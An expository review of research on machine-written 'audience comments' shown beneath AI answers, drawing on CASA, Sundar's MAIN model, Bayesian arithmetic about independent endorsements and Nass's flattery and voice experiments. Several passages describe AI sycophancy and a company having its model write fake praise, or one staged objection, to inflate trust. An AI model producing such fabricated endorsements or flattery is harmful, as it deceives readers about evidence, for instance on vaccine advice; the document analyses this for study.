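# Synthetic audience comments and what users believe about AI output

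## What synthetic audience comments are

A synthetic audience comment is a comment or other reaction that a machine writes and an interface shows as if it came from an audience. For example, a person asks an AI system how often adults need vaccines. The system answers that most adults need a flu shot every year and a tetanus booster every ten years, and five short comments appear beneath the answer. Four praise it ("Same as my pharmacist told me") and one doubts it ("I thought tetanus was every five years?"). A language model wrote all five, and the pharmacist is made up. The question is whether such comments change what the person believes about the answer, and whether they do so in the same way as comments from five people.

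Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran 11,372 queries through Google across seven countries, and 51 percent of the health queries returned an AI answer. They then ran an experiment with 4,927 American adults in which one of the nine test questions was how often adults need vaccines. Some participants saw the AI answer together with a percentage of "users who found this helpful". The researchers did not get this percentage from real users but drew it at random, from 65 to 95 percent for favourable feedback and from 5 to 35 percent for unfavourable. Participants trusted the answers less when the percentage was low than when it was high. This is close to the vaccine example, although a percentage gives no reasons and does not suggest any particular person.

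### Three facts about a reaction

Studies of audience reactions often fail to distinguish three facts: whether a person or a machine produced the reaction, which of the two the reader thinks produced it, and whether the reaction is about an AI system's output or a human's work. The reader's belief depends largely on the source label, meaning whatever the page tells the reader about the writer, and this label can be false. Each fact can vary independently, which gives eight combinations.

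| Who wrote the reaction | Who the reader thinks wrote it | Under an AI answer | Under human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | Patients comment on the AI's vaccine answer | Patients comment on a doctor's article |
| People | A machine | Staff write comments that the page labels as AI | Staff do the same under a doctor's article |
| A machine | People | **AI comments that pass for patients' comments** | Fake patient comments on a doctor's article |
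| A machine | A machine | **Comments that the page openly labels as AI** | Openly artificial comments on a doctor's article |

In the two bold cells, AI-written comments appear under AI output. The cells differ only in what the reader believes, and a reader who is unsure who wrote the comments, or has never thought about it, falls somewhere between them. Some research has studied situations similar to the lower cell. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which participants stated an opinion and then watched two robots reach a consensus, which affected how confident the participants were.

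Keeping the facts apart matters because each can have its own effect. If machine-written comments persuade less than human-written ones, the reason may be the label or worse writing. Experimenters can isolate the label's effect by holding everything else constant. *A Systematic Review of Social Presence* (Oh, Bailenson and Welch, 2018) reports that Appel and colleagues did this with 90 participants who interacted with a computer-controlled character. Those who believed the character was a real person felt more strongly that they were with someone than those who believed it was an artificial intelligence.

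The subject of the comments can matter too. Li and Aral showed participants identical information either as AI output or as ordinary search results. Participants trusted the information less, and were less willing to share it, when they believed an AI had produced it. Readers who see praise under an AI answer may therefore trust the answer less to begin with than they would other content. The evidence for lower trust is weaker than the evidence for less willingness to share, because the trust result was the only one whose significance level changed when the researchers randomly reshuffled the treatment assignments as a check.

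Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass (1996) claimed that people respond to media and computers much as they respond to real people and places. This claim, called the Media Equation, is the reason to expect machine-written comments to have any effect. If it extends to comments, the five reactions should sway the reader somewhat as five people's reactions would, perhaps even when the reader knows a machine wrote them.

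### Social cues and social presence

A social cue is any feature of an interface that suggests a person or group is present, such as a name, a voice, a comment or a count of likes. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, distinguish the cue from the social signal, which is the meaning an observer reads into it. For example, a smiling face is a cue, and the emotion a viewer infers from it is a signal. They also argue that a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice and a humanlike or animal-like shape are "primary" cues, each sufficient on its own to produce a social response. They class language as a weaker, "secondary" cue that sometimes produces a social response, more readily when it is informal and warm than when it is formal and cold.

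By that ranking, five lines of text are a weak stimulus, though the chatty tone of online comments should make them stronger. But the ranking concerns machines that act like people, and remarks from apparent bystanders may work differently. The typology in *Explicating Cues* (Xu and Liao, 2020) fits comments better. Besides signals such as voice and gaze, it includes marks of group membership, elements of the message (wording, emoji, timing) and features of the technology, including bandwagon cues, which show that many other people approve. The vaccine comments could contain all of these except voice and gaze.

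Xu and Liao also separate cues by origin. Researchers who study people talking through computers have mostly treated cues as something a person sends and the medium reduces, while those who study people using computers have treated them as something a designer builds in. Synthetic comments are built in by a designer but look as if people sent them.

Social presence is the sense of being with another person or mind while using a medium. John Short, Ederyn Williams and Bruce Christie introduced the term in 1976 to compare telecommunication media, and defined it as the "degree of salience of the other person in the interaction" and the salience this gives to the relationship. They regarded it as a quality of the medium, and measured it by asking people to rate media on four seven-point scales: unsociable to sociable, insensitive to sensitive, cold to warm, and impersonal to personal. Kreijns,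 Xu and Weidlich (2021), in *Social Presence*, object that these scales measure attitudes towards the medium and fail to capture how real the other person seems, which is what the definition describes.

The original definition assumed that there was another person. Later definitions relaxed this, and one by Frank Biocca and colleagues, among the many that Kreijns and colleagues collect, expressly allows the other to be an artificial being. Cheng, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents*, point to ELIZA, an early text-only dialogue program, as evidence that the extension was needed, since its users could respond as if they were talking with a real person. The same term now covers both the sense that somebody is on the other side of the medium and the sense that the machine itself is somebody. The vaccine page could produce both at once, since the answer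 could seem to come from a kind of adviser and the comments from other patients, who do not exist. A questionnaire that measures only how warm or personal the page felt would not distinguish the two.

Believing that a human is there does not reliably increase social presence. Oh and colleagues reviewed 152 studies of what produces social presence. Twelve of them compared a character that participants believed a human controlled with one they believed a computer controlled. Social presence was higher with the supposed human in six of the twelve, made up of four of the five studies published before 2010 and two of the seven later ones. Oh and colleagues suggest that users have come to expect different things of humans and programs on a screen, or may doubt what experimenters tell them. Most of this work used virtual characters rather than written comments, but in one of the reviewed studies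 152 participants read online reviews, and a profile picture increased social presence.

### Informational and normative influence

A sense that others are present does not by itself explain why a reader would change their mind. Social psychologists usually give two reasons, which Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard set out in 1955. Cooper (2026) quotes their original wording in *Identity and entitlement in accounts of (morally) normative and informational social influence*. Informational influence is "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". Normative influence is "an influence to conform with the positive expectations of another", and people conform in this way to gain acceptance or avoid disapproval.

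The comment about the pharmacist exerts informational influence if the reader takes it as evidence that a pharmacist agrees with the answer, and normative influence if the reader would feel foolish disagreeing with four people. Informational influence probably matters more for someone reading alone on a phone, who has nobody to please, at least until they decide to post a comment themselves.

How much agreement is worth as evidence depends on independence, the degree to which people reached their opinions separately. An experiment by Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, allows some arithmetic. Sixty participants played an assistant physician who had to choose between appendicitis and sigmoid diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel. They saw one symptom and up to three diagnoses from human or AI clinicians.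 Each piece of evidence was independent and pointed to the right disease two times in three. If both diseases are equally likely at the start, Bayes' theorem makes the probability of a disease depend only on its lead *d*, the number of pieces of evidence for it minus the number against:

$$p = \frac{2^d}{2^d + 1}$$

A lead of one gives 0.67, a lead of two 0.80, and a lead of three 0.89.

Under this rule, if five people had each judged the vaccine answer separately, and each was right two times in three, four favourable comments and one unfavourable would give a lead of three and a 0.89 probability that the answer was correct. Five favourable comments would give 0.97. But if one model with the same reliability formed one judgement and expressed it five times, the comments would count as a single opinion, giving 0.67. If the model had been instructed to write praise, they would provide no evidence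 at all. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) argues that it is trivial to set up many AI agents on the same source of data, so the number that hold an opinion has no bearing on whether it is right. A reader who thinks five separate people wrote the comments has no way of seeing that their number is irrelevant.

Researchers disagree about whether machines exert both informational and normative influence. When two advisers were equally accurate, Zhong and colleagues counted any extra weight participants gave to one of them as normative influence. In their first study, AI advisers had about as much informational influence as human advisers but less normative influence. The measure is debatable, since participants might also have given a human doctor extra weight because they still believed doctors know better, despite the instructions about accuracy. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) cites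 studies with contrary findings. In some, several AI personas that shared the participants' identity produced normative conformity through a sense of belonging. Another suggested that informational conformity may not arise at all, because users regard AI as a tool for calculation or search and do not treat agreement among agents as a sign of reliability.

### What studies measure

"The comments worked" can mean at least five things. The most direct is that people changed their belief in the claim, here that adults need a tetanus booster every ten years. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) measured beliefs before and after people read an AI answer, and separated switching stance from changing how strongly they held a view. A second meaning is a change in rated credibility, which is how people judge the answer as information. Li and Aral asked participants how far they agreed, on a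 seven-point scale, that a response was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. A third is a change in confidence, which is how sure people are of their own judgement. Zhong and colleagues had participants choose a disease and then state, from 50 to 100 percent, how likely they were to be right, with a small bonus for a well-calibrated figure.

Willingness to share is usually a stated intention. Li and Aral, for example, asked whether participants would pass the response to a friend interested in the topic. Behaviour is what people do, such as clicking a link, reading for longer or booking the booster. Many experiments ask about intentions and don't measure behaviour.

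One of these outcomes can occur without the others. A reader who already believed in the ten-year interval can become more confident in it without changing their mind. Another may find the answer credible but still follow a different schedule recommended by their own doctor. Whether a reader shares the answer with a friend depends partly on what the friend needs. People also sometimes repeat what a group says without believing it. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* calls this compliance, as opposed to acceptance, in which the private attitude changes too. A reader who clicks "helpful" because everyone else did may have complied without accepting the answer.

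In Li and Aral's results on adult vaccines, unfavourable feedback significantly lowered trust compared with favourable feedback, but did not significantly lower willingness to share. On universal healthcare, it significantly lowered willingness to share but not trust. These differences in significance are weak evidence that the effects differ in size, so they are better read as a reason not to substitute one measure for the other.

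*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found similarly uneven effects from AI summaries alone. Summaries that stressed benefits changed attitudes among readers whose trust in AI scored above 3.43, but changed behavioural intentions only among those who scored above 4.37. Summaries that stressed harms changed both intentions and support for policies among readers with trust scores from about 3.4.

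Outcomes sometimes change together. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) recorded both the change in participants' confidence and whether the assistant persuaded them. Feedback after each conversation widened the gap between helpful and unhelpful assistants on both measures, by 28 percentage points for confidence.

Behaviour is the hardest of the five to predict from ratings. When Li and Aral's participants trusted AI results more, they clicked on them more and spent less time evaluating them. But participants who saw social feedback clicked less than those who saw the AI answer without it, and spent about as long on the page. Clicks and time on the page also don't measure whether anyone went on to get a vaccine.

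## What theories of social response predict

Whether synthetic comments should change any of these outcomes depends on why people respond socially to machines. Reeves and Nass (1996) argued in *The Media Equation* that people follow the rule "When in doubt, treat it as human" for evolutionary reasons. For nearly all of the 200,000 years in which modern humans have existed, anything that behaved socially was a person, so it was safe to respond automatically to social behaviour. Television and computers arrived too recently for the brain to adapt, so people still respond to them as they would to other people.

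Later theories are based on different mental habits, and one simpler alternative requires no special habit. Their predictions differ most when a page openly labels its comments as AI-written.

### Mindless response

According to Reeves and Nass, very small cues are enough to prompt social responses to a computer. In their experiments, people were polite to a computer that showed only text on a black-and-white screen, and adding a voice didn't make them more polite. They also claimed that everyone responds this way, having found social responses in children, students, business people and technology experts. Participants later denied that they had been polite to a machine. On this view, a reader who reports ignoring five comments because a bot wrote them could be mistaken. Only a comparison with readers who saw no comments would show whether the comments had an effect.

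Reeves and Nass illustrate the point with a story about a congressional hearing on television violence. The entertainer Shari Lewis brought her hand puppet, Lamb Chop, and gave a statement in its voice. A senator then asked Lewis whether she agreed with Lamb Chop, treating one person's opinion as two. A reader makes much the same mistake by counting a model's praise of its own answer as a second opinion.

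*Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) explained social responses to computers as mindlessness, an idea taken from the psychologist Ellen Langer. People act mindlessly when something familiar about a situation sets off an old habit and they stop noticing the details that don't fit. The relevant habits are social scripts, remembered sequences of behaviour such as thanking someone who has helped. A computer that uses words, reacts to the user and does a job that people used to do can set off a script learned from dealing with people. The user knows that the computer isn't a person but doesn't apply that knowledge at the time.

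In the vaccine example, a name and a chatty sentence could trigger the script for hearing from a fellow patient. The reader would then give the remark some weight without asking who wrote it. An "AI-generated" label might not help, since a reader can understand the label and still follow the script.

Reeves and Nass accept that people can overcome the social response by thinking, as filmgoers do when they remind themselves that it's only a movie. But this takes effort, is hard to keep up, and tends to fail when people are tired or distracted. A prominent label therefore has some chance of working on a reader who is deciding whether to book a booster, but a small grey one is much less likely to work on a reader who is scrolling.

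The account also has limits, which *Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) sets out. CASA stands for "computers are social actors", the research programme in which Nass and his colleagues repeated experiments on human interaction with a computer in place of one of the people. The account applies only if the machine shows enough social cues. Nobody has defined how many are enough, but a stapler with googly eyes glued to it does not qualify. The user must also treat the machine as the source of the message rather than a channel through which a person sends it.

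A reader who believes that patients wrote the synthetic comments regards the computer as a channel rather than the source, and responds as they would to any other page of reviews. Ordinary social psychology can explain this response, even though the belief is false. An experiment with unlabelled AI comments therefore can't show that people treat machines as people, however large the effect. Testing that claim requires comments that readers know are artificial.

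### Two explanations that Nass and his colleagues rejected

Nass and Moon concluded that anthropomorphism, which they defined as a "thoughtful, sincere belief that the object has human characteristics" (quoted in Lombard and Xu), could not explain the results. The participants in the politeness experiments used computers daily, and many wrote programs. When Reeves and Nass told them the prediction afterwards, all of them said they would never change an evaluation to be polite to a computer.

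Another possibility is that users are being polite to the programmer, who is a real person with feelings. Reeves and Nass gave two reasons against this. When they asked participants whether they had considered the programmer, nobody said yes. Participants also rated a computer more highly when that computer asked for the ratings than when a second computer did, although they assumed that one programmer was responsible for both. Politeness to the programmer should have raised both sets of ratings equally.

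The comparison between machines is the better argument. The other evidence is what participants said about their own thoughts, and Reeves and Nass elsewhere warn that people cannot report these responses reliably. If participants could be polite to a computer without knowing it, they could also have briefly sensed a person behind it without knowing it. Their denials are evidence against a considered belief that the computer was human, but less clearly against a momentary one.

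Sundar and Nass (2000) tested this more directly in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*. All participants had the same interaction with computers, but the researchers told some that they were dealing with computers and others that they were dealing with the software's programmers. If people think of the programmer anyway, both groups should respond the same way. Later researchers generally take this work as evidence that people can treat a computer as a source in its own right.

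For synthetic comments, the company that runs the AI system would take the programmer's place. A reader who thinks of the company would treat five favourable comments as one firm advertising its own product and discount them, while a reader who responds mindlessly would treat them as coming from five speakers. Lee and Nass suggest in *The Multiple Source Effect and Synthesized Speech* that text might have this effect because readers understand written language by imagining a speaker. Readers would then imagine five speakers for five comments under different names, even though one model wrote them all.

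### Heuristics about crowds and machines

*The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) proposes a theory of credibility that does not require the reader to treat the machine as a person. The model is named after four features of digital media: modality, agency, interactivity and navigability. Each feature supplies cues that bring to mind heuristics, or rules of thumb, about quality, which the reader uses to judge the content's credibility. The reader must notice the cue, recall the rule easily, and find it relevant to the judgement. The reader may then judge by the rule alone, or the rule may bias a closer reading. For example, someone who has seen four people approve of an answer may read it looking for its merits.

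Two of these heuristics apply to synthetic comments. The bandwagon heuristic is that if others think something is good, I should think so too. The machine heuristic is that if a machine did something, it did so objectively and without ideological bias. Sundar uses both to explain an earlier experiment in which participants read identical news stories but were told that the stories had been selected by news editors, other users, the computer or the participants themselves. Participants rated the stories higher in quality when the computer had supposedly chosen them than when editors had. Overall, their favourite source was "other users".

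The vaccine comments could also trigger other heuristics. A pharmacist's approval, even secondhand, fits the authority heuristic, by which people trust official or expert sources. Another heuristic is based on social presence, and Sundar suggests that it may alternate with the machine heuristic depending on the content. The machine heuristic would add credibility for objective tasks such as selecting news, while social presence would add it for emotional and social matters.

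The MAIN model clearly predicts that readers will take unlabelled comments for the views of a crowd and believe the answer. Sundar told Project Information Literacy, which studies how people find and use information, that bandwagon cues make people less likely to question a story and more likely to forward it, often without reading it. If so, comments could increase sharing even among readers whose beliefs about boosters don't change.

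A label makes the prediction much less certain. It may stop readers from treating the commenters as a crowd, but it may also lead them to see each comment as objective because a machine wrote it, and the model has no general rule for which effect is larger. Machines also have a mixed reputation. *Machine heuristic* (2024), which developed a questionnaire to measure how strongly people hold the heuristic, identified six groups of words that people apply to machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. A reader who thinks of machines as expert and fair might welcome an AI comment on tetanus, while one who thinks of them as rigid and superfluous might skip it.

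Labels may also be losing their effect. *Normalizing AI* (Jung, Piercy and Spence, 2026) found that people recognised whether a source was human or AI but did not consistently evaluate the two differently. A difference appeared only among participants who scored high on the machine heuristic. Because that result came from a post hoc analysis, it is better treated as a hypothesis about who responds to labels than as an established exception.

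CASA and the machine heuristic make different predictions about inattentive readers. CASA predicts that they forget the commenter is a machine and treat it like a person, while the machine heuristic predicts that they rely on a stereotype of machines, which requires remembering that the commenter is one. An experiment could test the two by giving some readers a distracting task. Distraction should shrink the difference between responses to labelled and unlabelled comments if CASA is right, and preserve or widen it if readers are relying on the machine heuristic.

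### Scripts learned from machines

Gambino and colleagues accept that people follow scripts mindlessly but dispute where the scripts come from. In the 1990s most people had little experience of machines that behaved socially, so they had only human scripts to use. Computer ownership among American households rose from less than 40 percent in 1997 to more than 80 percent in 2016, and many people now talk to voice assistants every day. These people may have learned separate scripts for machines, which they can apply just as mindlessly as human ones.

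This offers a new explanation for experiments in which people failed to treat a machine like a person. The participants may have stopped to think, as CASA allows, or they may have followed a machine script without thinking. Gambino and colleagues support the second explanation with studies that followed users over time. In one, children's social responses to robots declined as the robots failed to meet their expectations. In another, users had no trust in a smartphone assistant at first but developed it over two months. Both studies show that responses change with experience, but neither shows directly that people had learned a new script.

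On this theory, the effect of a label depends on what readers have learned from earlier AI comments. Readers may skip the comments by habit, as they skip advertisements, if they have found them empty, or trust them by habit if they have found them useful. The effect should also change as the comments become common, so results from one year may not hold the next. The theory's weakness is that it doesn't specify in advance what the scripts contain. Gambino and colleagues call for exploratory research to identify them, and until that is done, the theory is compatible with a positive effect, a negative one or none.

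They also raise the possibility that people will apply scripts learned from machines to other people. In comment sections, readers who have learned to discount AI comments would then start to discount comments from real patients as well.

### Media as social actors

Lombard and Xu call their revision of CASA the "media are social actors" paradigm. They rank cues, with faces and human-sounding voices above language, to help explain when mindless responses occur. Nass and Moon had admitted they could not say this precisely. Lombard and Xu propose that many strong cues produce a mindless response. When the cues are few or weak, a person who still responds socially is probably doing so deliberately, as when a driver names a cherished car.

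Text comments offer mostly weak cues, so this theory predicts a smaller automatic effect than Reeves and Nass would expect from the same page. It also predicts that the quality of cues matters more than their quantity. Adding a human voice to one comment should therefore do more to make the machine seem like a social being than adding several friendly phrases. The theory has no specific proposition about the number of commenters, which is different from the number of cues.

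Lombard and Xu also expect people to differ. They cite a finding that analytical people responded less to a computer's flattery than intuitive people did, and list age, culture, expectations and the task among other influences. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute. They hold that people may respond to machines in distinctive ways and still be responding socially, just as people treat children, strangers and friends differently. The theory would then be compatible with readers giving AI comments either less weight than human ones or the same weight.

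Social cues can also improve attitudes towards something other than the thing that displays them. In *CASA renovations*, Ratan, Jang and colleagues (2025) found that social cues in an electric scooter rental app led to more positive attitudes towards the scooter. They suggest that the cues may have made the scooter seem more human. Friendly comments could likewise make an AI answer more appealing without giving anyone a reason to believe it, so an experiment that measured only liking would not show whether the comments affected belief.

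### Inference from evidence

Readers may instead simply be treating the comments as evidence, in which case Bayes' theorem again sets how much they should change their minds. In the example of the two diseases, both were equally likely at the start. More generally, the calculation begins from the odds of a claim, which are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each independent endorsement multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which compares how often commenters endorse right answers with how often they endorse wrong ones. For *n* independent endorsements:

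$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \left(\frac{P(\text{endorse} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{endorse} \mid \text{wrong})}\right)^n$$

Suppose a reader starts out 60 percent sure that the AI's vaccine answer is right, which gives odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Suppose also that commenters endorse right answers 70 percent of the time and wrong ones 40 percent of the time, a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. Five independent endorsements multiply the odds by 1.75⁵, or about 16.4. This raises the odds to about 24.6, so the reader should be about 96 percent sure.

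If the five comments express a single opinion, the ratio applies only once and belief rises to about 0.72. If a company has its model write praise for every answer, the ratio is 1 and belief stays at 0.6.

Readers often can't tell whether comments are independent or staged, and even a little suspicion of staging makes unanimous praise much weaker evidence that an answer is right. Five independent commenters would all endorse a right answer only about 17 percent of the time (0.7 to the fifth power) and a wrong one about 1 percent of the time, whereas staged comments are always favourable. Unanimous praise therefore suggests staging as well as a right answer. If a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the comments are staged and a 90 percent chance that they are independent, the probability of unanimous praise is 0.9 × 0.168 + 0.1, or 0.251, for a right answer and 0.9 × 0.010 + 0.1,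 or 0.109, for a wrong one. The ratio of these probabilities is 2.3, compared with 16.4 if the reader were certain that the comments were independent.

| What the reader thinks of five favourable comments | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent opinions | 16.4 | 0.96 |
| 10 percent chance of staging, otherwise independent | 2.3 | 0.78 |
| One opinion expressed five times | 1.75 | 0.72 |
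| 50 percent chance of staging, otherwise independent | 1.16 | 0.63 |
| Certainly staged | 1 | 0.60 |

The doubtful comment about tetanus can make a slightly suspicious reader more confident in the answer. Assume that commenters who don't endorse an answer express doubt about it, which they do for 30 percent of right answers and 60 percent of wrong ones. One doubtful comment then halves the odds that the answer is right. A reader who treats the comments as independent reaches a belief of 0.96 after five favourable comments, and 0.88 after four favourable comments and one doubtful one. A slightly suspicious reader reaches only 0.78 when all five are favourable, because they may be staged. If this reader assumes that staged comments are always favourable, the doubtful comment rules out staging and belief rises to 0.88. A company could exploit this by having its model write one mild objection.

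According to the inference account, a label matters only for what it implies about reliability and independence. An "AI-generated" label should reduce the comments' influence if readers conclude that one model wrote them all or that the company wanted praise. But if five separately developed models had each checked the answer against medical guidance, a reader might reasonably give their agreement more weight than agreement among five anonymous patients.

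The calculation also applies only to claims that can be right or wrong, such as the ten-year booster interval. Whether a country should have universal healthcare depends partly on what people value. Comments from real people at least show what some people want, which may matter to a reader, particularly if the commenters seem similar to them. A model's comment gives much less information about what people want. Readers who reason from evidence should therefore discount labelled AI comments more heavily on questions of value than on questions of fact.

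### Where the predictions differ

None of these theorists was writing about AI comments under an AI answer, so the predictions in the table extend their ideas to a new case. Finding that a label reduces the comments' influence would not do much to distinguish the theories, because most of them can allow for it. Varying the number of labelled comments would be more informative. If readers know that one model wrote all the comments and that they repeat a single judgement, five comments should persuade a reader who treats them as evidence no more than one does. Any extra influence would suggest that readers are responding to the number of comments.

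| Theory | Effect of an AI label | More voices | Visible independence | Fact or value questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mindless response | Small, unless readers stop to think | More influence, even from one known model | Little effect | Influence on both |
| MAIN model | Weakens the crowd effect but may add trust in machines | More influence if they count as a crowd | Little effect on quick judgements | Labelled comments do better on facts |
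| Scripts learned from machines | Depends on experience with AI comments | Depends on the script | Depends on the script | Depends on what readers think machines are good at |
| Media are social actors | Matters less when cues are strong | No specific prediction | No specific prediction | Varies with context |
| Inference from evidence | Depends on what it implies about reliability and independence | More influence only if the opinions are separate | Large effect | Labelled comments do better on facts |

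## The founding experiments and later attempts to repeat them

Much of the evidence behind these theories comes from experiments that Clifford Nass and his colleagues ran at Stanford University in the 1990s and early 2000s. None used AI-written comments, but several used fairly similar setups, in which computers praised themselves, gave advice or flattered the user, or artificial voices read book reviews aloud.

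### The recipe and the politeness experiment

Reeves and Nass set out the CASA method as a series of steps. The researcher picks a finding about how people treat each other, for example that people like those who flatter them, and replaces one of the people with a computer. The finding then becomes a prediction that people will like computers that flatter them. To test it, the researcher repeats the original experiment with a computer tutor in place of a human one, sees whether the rule still holds and works out what follows for designers.

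Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber published the best-known use of the recipe, a study of politeness, in 1994. Reeves and Nass explain the politeness rule with the example of Ed Koch, a mayor of New York who liked to ask people "How am I doing?" Most people would tell Koch he was doing well, but might give a pollster a harsher answer.

In the experiment, a computer presented each student with 20 facts about American life, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. After each fact, the student reported how much they already knew, supposedly so that the computer could choose suitable facts, though everybody got the same 20 in the same order. The computer then gave a 12-question test, marked the same eight answers correct for every student, and displayed praise for its own teaching. Finally, some students rated the session on the same computer, some on a second computer and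 some on paper.

*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) reports that each group had ten students. Ratings given on the computer that had done the teaching averaged 5.6, compared with 4.5 on the other computer. They also varied less on the teaching computer, with an average standard deviation of 2.0 against 2.5. The researchers had predicted this too, because polite answers tend to be more alike than honest ones.

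The reported test statistic implies a very large effect, a gap of about 1.6 standard deviations. But with ten people per group, a gap must exceed about 0.9 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so small experiments that reach significance tend to overestimate the true effect. Reeves and Nass report the same pattern in further versions of the experiment with a paper questionnaire and with voices. That makes a fluke less likely, although the same research group ran all of them.

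The experiment also provides little evidence about belief. Every student saw the computer praise itself, so the design cannot show whether the praise changed anyone's opinion of the teaching. It only compares what students told one machine with what they told another. Being polite means giving a kinder verdict than one holds, so a positive result is evidence of compliance. A reader who clicks "helpful" under the vaccine answer might be polite in the same way. To test belief, the researchers would have needed a group whose computer did not praise itself, and every student would have had to give their ratings somewhere other than on the computer that taught them.

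### Advice from a computer teammate

An experiment on conformity comes closer to measuring belief. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) asked 56 students to rank 12 items, including a flashlight, a quart of water and a cosmetic mirror, by their importance for survival in a desert. Each student then exchanged typed remarks about each item with a computer that had a different ranking. The program derived its ranking from the student's own, moving the student's second item to fifth, for example, so that everyone faced the same amount of disagreement. After the exchange, the students ranked the items again.

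The researchers varied two things known to turn people into a team, shared identity and interdependence. To vary identity, they put half the students on the "blue team" with a "blue computer" and made each of the others a "blue individual" working with a "green computer". To vary interdependence, they told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the rest that only their own work would count.

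Students whose evaluation was tied to the computer's moved their own rankings closer to the computer's rankings than the other students did, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations. They also rated its information as better and friendlier, although everyone received the same information. The team name had no detectable effect on any measure.

Nass and colleagues concluded that being on a team with a computer has the same effects as being on a team with a person. But the effects appeared only when participants were told that their results depended on the computer's, and a shared team name made no difference. In an earlier study of people that they cite, badges and a team name were enough to make members more open to each other's messages. Nass and colleagues suggest that a name might fail among people too, if the experimenter has just told them that their results don't depend on each other. Their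 result is still a reason to doubt that a group label alone, such as "fellow patient" on a synthetic comment, would have much effect.

Interdependence also gives students ordinary reasons to agree with a computer, even if they don't see it as a social being. Students whose evaluation depended on the computer's work may have studied its suggestions more carefully, or may have thought that a joint evaluation called for a joint answer. The experiment had no group with a human teammate, so it couldn't show whether a person would have had more influence. Someone who reads comments under a vaccine answer doesn't share an evaluation with the commenters, so the condition that produced conformity in the experiment would usually be missing.

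### Flattery

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, tested the flattery rule on 41 people who played a game in which they thought of an animal and a computer tried to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Players received sincere praise, flattery or neutral feedback. The flattered players knew the praise had nothing to do with how well they had done, but they still felt better, thought they had performed better and rated the computer more highly than players who got neutral feedback. The sincerely praised players responded similarly.

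Praise that the players knew to be empty seems to have made them believe they had performed better. If so, a reader could know that the comments under an answer are worthless as evidence and still think better of the answer after reading them. But people may be unusually ready to believe good things about themselves, and the vaccine comments praise the answer rather than the reader.

*コンピュータのメッセージがユーザーの気分と行為選択に及ぼす効果*, a later Japanese paper on how a computer's messages affect users' moods and choices, used a similar game with 60 participants and found less of an effect from flattery. The flattering computer made players calmer and more relaxed, but they did not think especially highly of it. The type of message also made no difference to whether they accepted the computer's suggestions and requests. The paper notes that flattery between people also doesn't make the flatterer more likeable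 or persuasive when the motive is obvious. Readers could easily guess the motive if a company's comments praised its own answer.

Chatbot researchers have returned to the subject under the name of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people are drawn to sycophantic models even though the validation can harm their judgement and make them less inclined to be considerate. Synthetic comments might have some of the same appeal when the reader already agrees with the answer, since praise for the answer then also validates the reader.

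Nass's popular book *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop* describes another way for a program to win people over. Nass and his colleagues altered Clippy, the animated paper clip in Microsoft's software, so that it sided with frustrated users and offered to help them send Microsoft a complaint about its help system. All 25 people who saw the new version loved it, but the result doesn't show whether anyone would have trusted Clippy's advice more.

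### Who chose the story

Sundar and Nass's 2001 news experiment, which Sundar explained with the bandwagon heuristic, has more to do with audiences. Participants most liked the stories that "other users" had supposedly chosen, but the researchers had made up those users. A fictitious audience therefore improved people's opinion of the content without giving any reason for liking it.

In the vaccine example, this would be closer to a count of likes than to a set of comments. The audience also passed for human and people had written the stories, so the setup differs from AI comments under an AI answer. And ratings of a news story's quality don't measure whether readers believed what it reported.

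In earlier work, Sundar and Nass also found that labels mattered. Groups given the labels "computer" and "programmer" responded differently. So did the groups in a second study, which replaced the programmer with a "networker", another person whom participants might imagine behind the machine. These results support CASA and show that a label alone can change people's responses, which counts against the expectation that an "AI-generated" label on comments will have little effect.

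### Five synthetic voices

Kwan Min Lee and Nass published the closest early test of a synthetic audience in 2004. They built a web page modelled on Amazon's, with three little-known novels and five favourable customer reviews of each, taken from Amazon. Forty students listened to the reviews. Half heard each book's five reviews in five different synthetic male voices, and the other half heard the same reviews in a single synthetic voice.

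Some students might have mistaken the voices for distorted recordings of real people. Lee and Nass therefore repeated the experiment with another 40 students, who first read how speech synthesis works, then typed a sentence into a demonstration site and heard several artificial voices speak it. The table gives the average scores in both experiments on ten-point scales.

| Outcome | One voice | Five voices | One voice, after lesson | Five voices, after lesson |
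|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own opinion of the books | 4.51 | 5.63 | 4.66 | 5.64 |
| Estimate of other readers' opinion | 4.99 | 5.93 | 5.30 | 6.08 |
| Social presence of the reviewers | 2.83 | 4.26 | 2.69 | 4.27 |
| Credibility of the website | 4.29 | 5.19 | 4.98 | 4.71 |

Five voices improved the students' opinion of the books by about 0.6 standard deviations in each experiment. Each result alone only just reaches the usual threshold for significance, but combining them gives a p-value of about 0.006. The lesson made almost no difference to the effect, so ignorance of the technology is unlikely to explain it.

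However, the lesson was about the voices, not about who had written the reviews. Customers had written them, and the site said so. A student who knew the voices were artificial could still believe, correctly, that five people had liked the book. In the vaccine example the opinions are artificial too, and this experiment doesn't show how people respond to artificial opinions. The reviews were also of novels by human authors, and liking a novel is different from believing a claim about tetanus.

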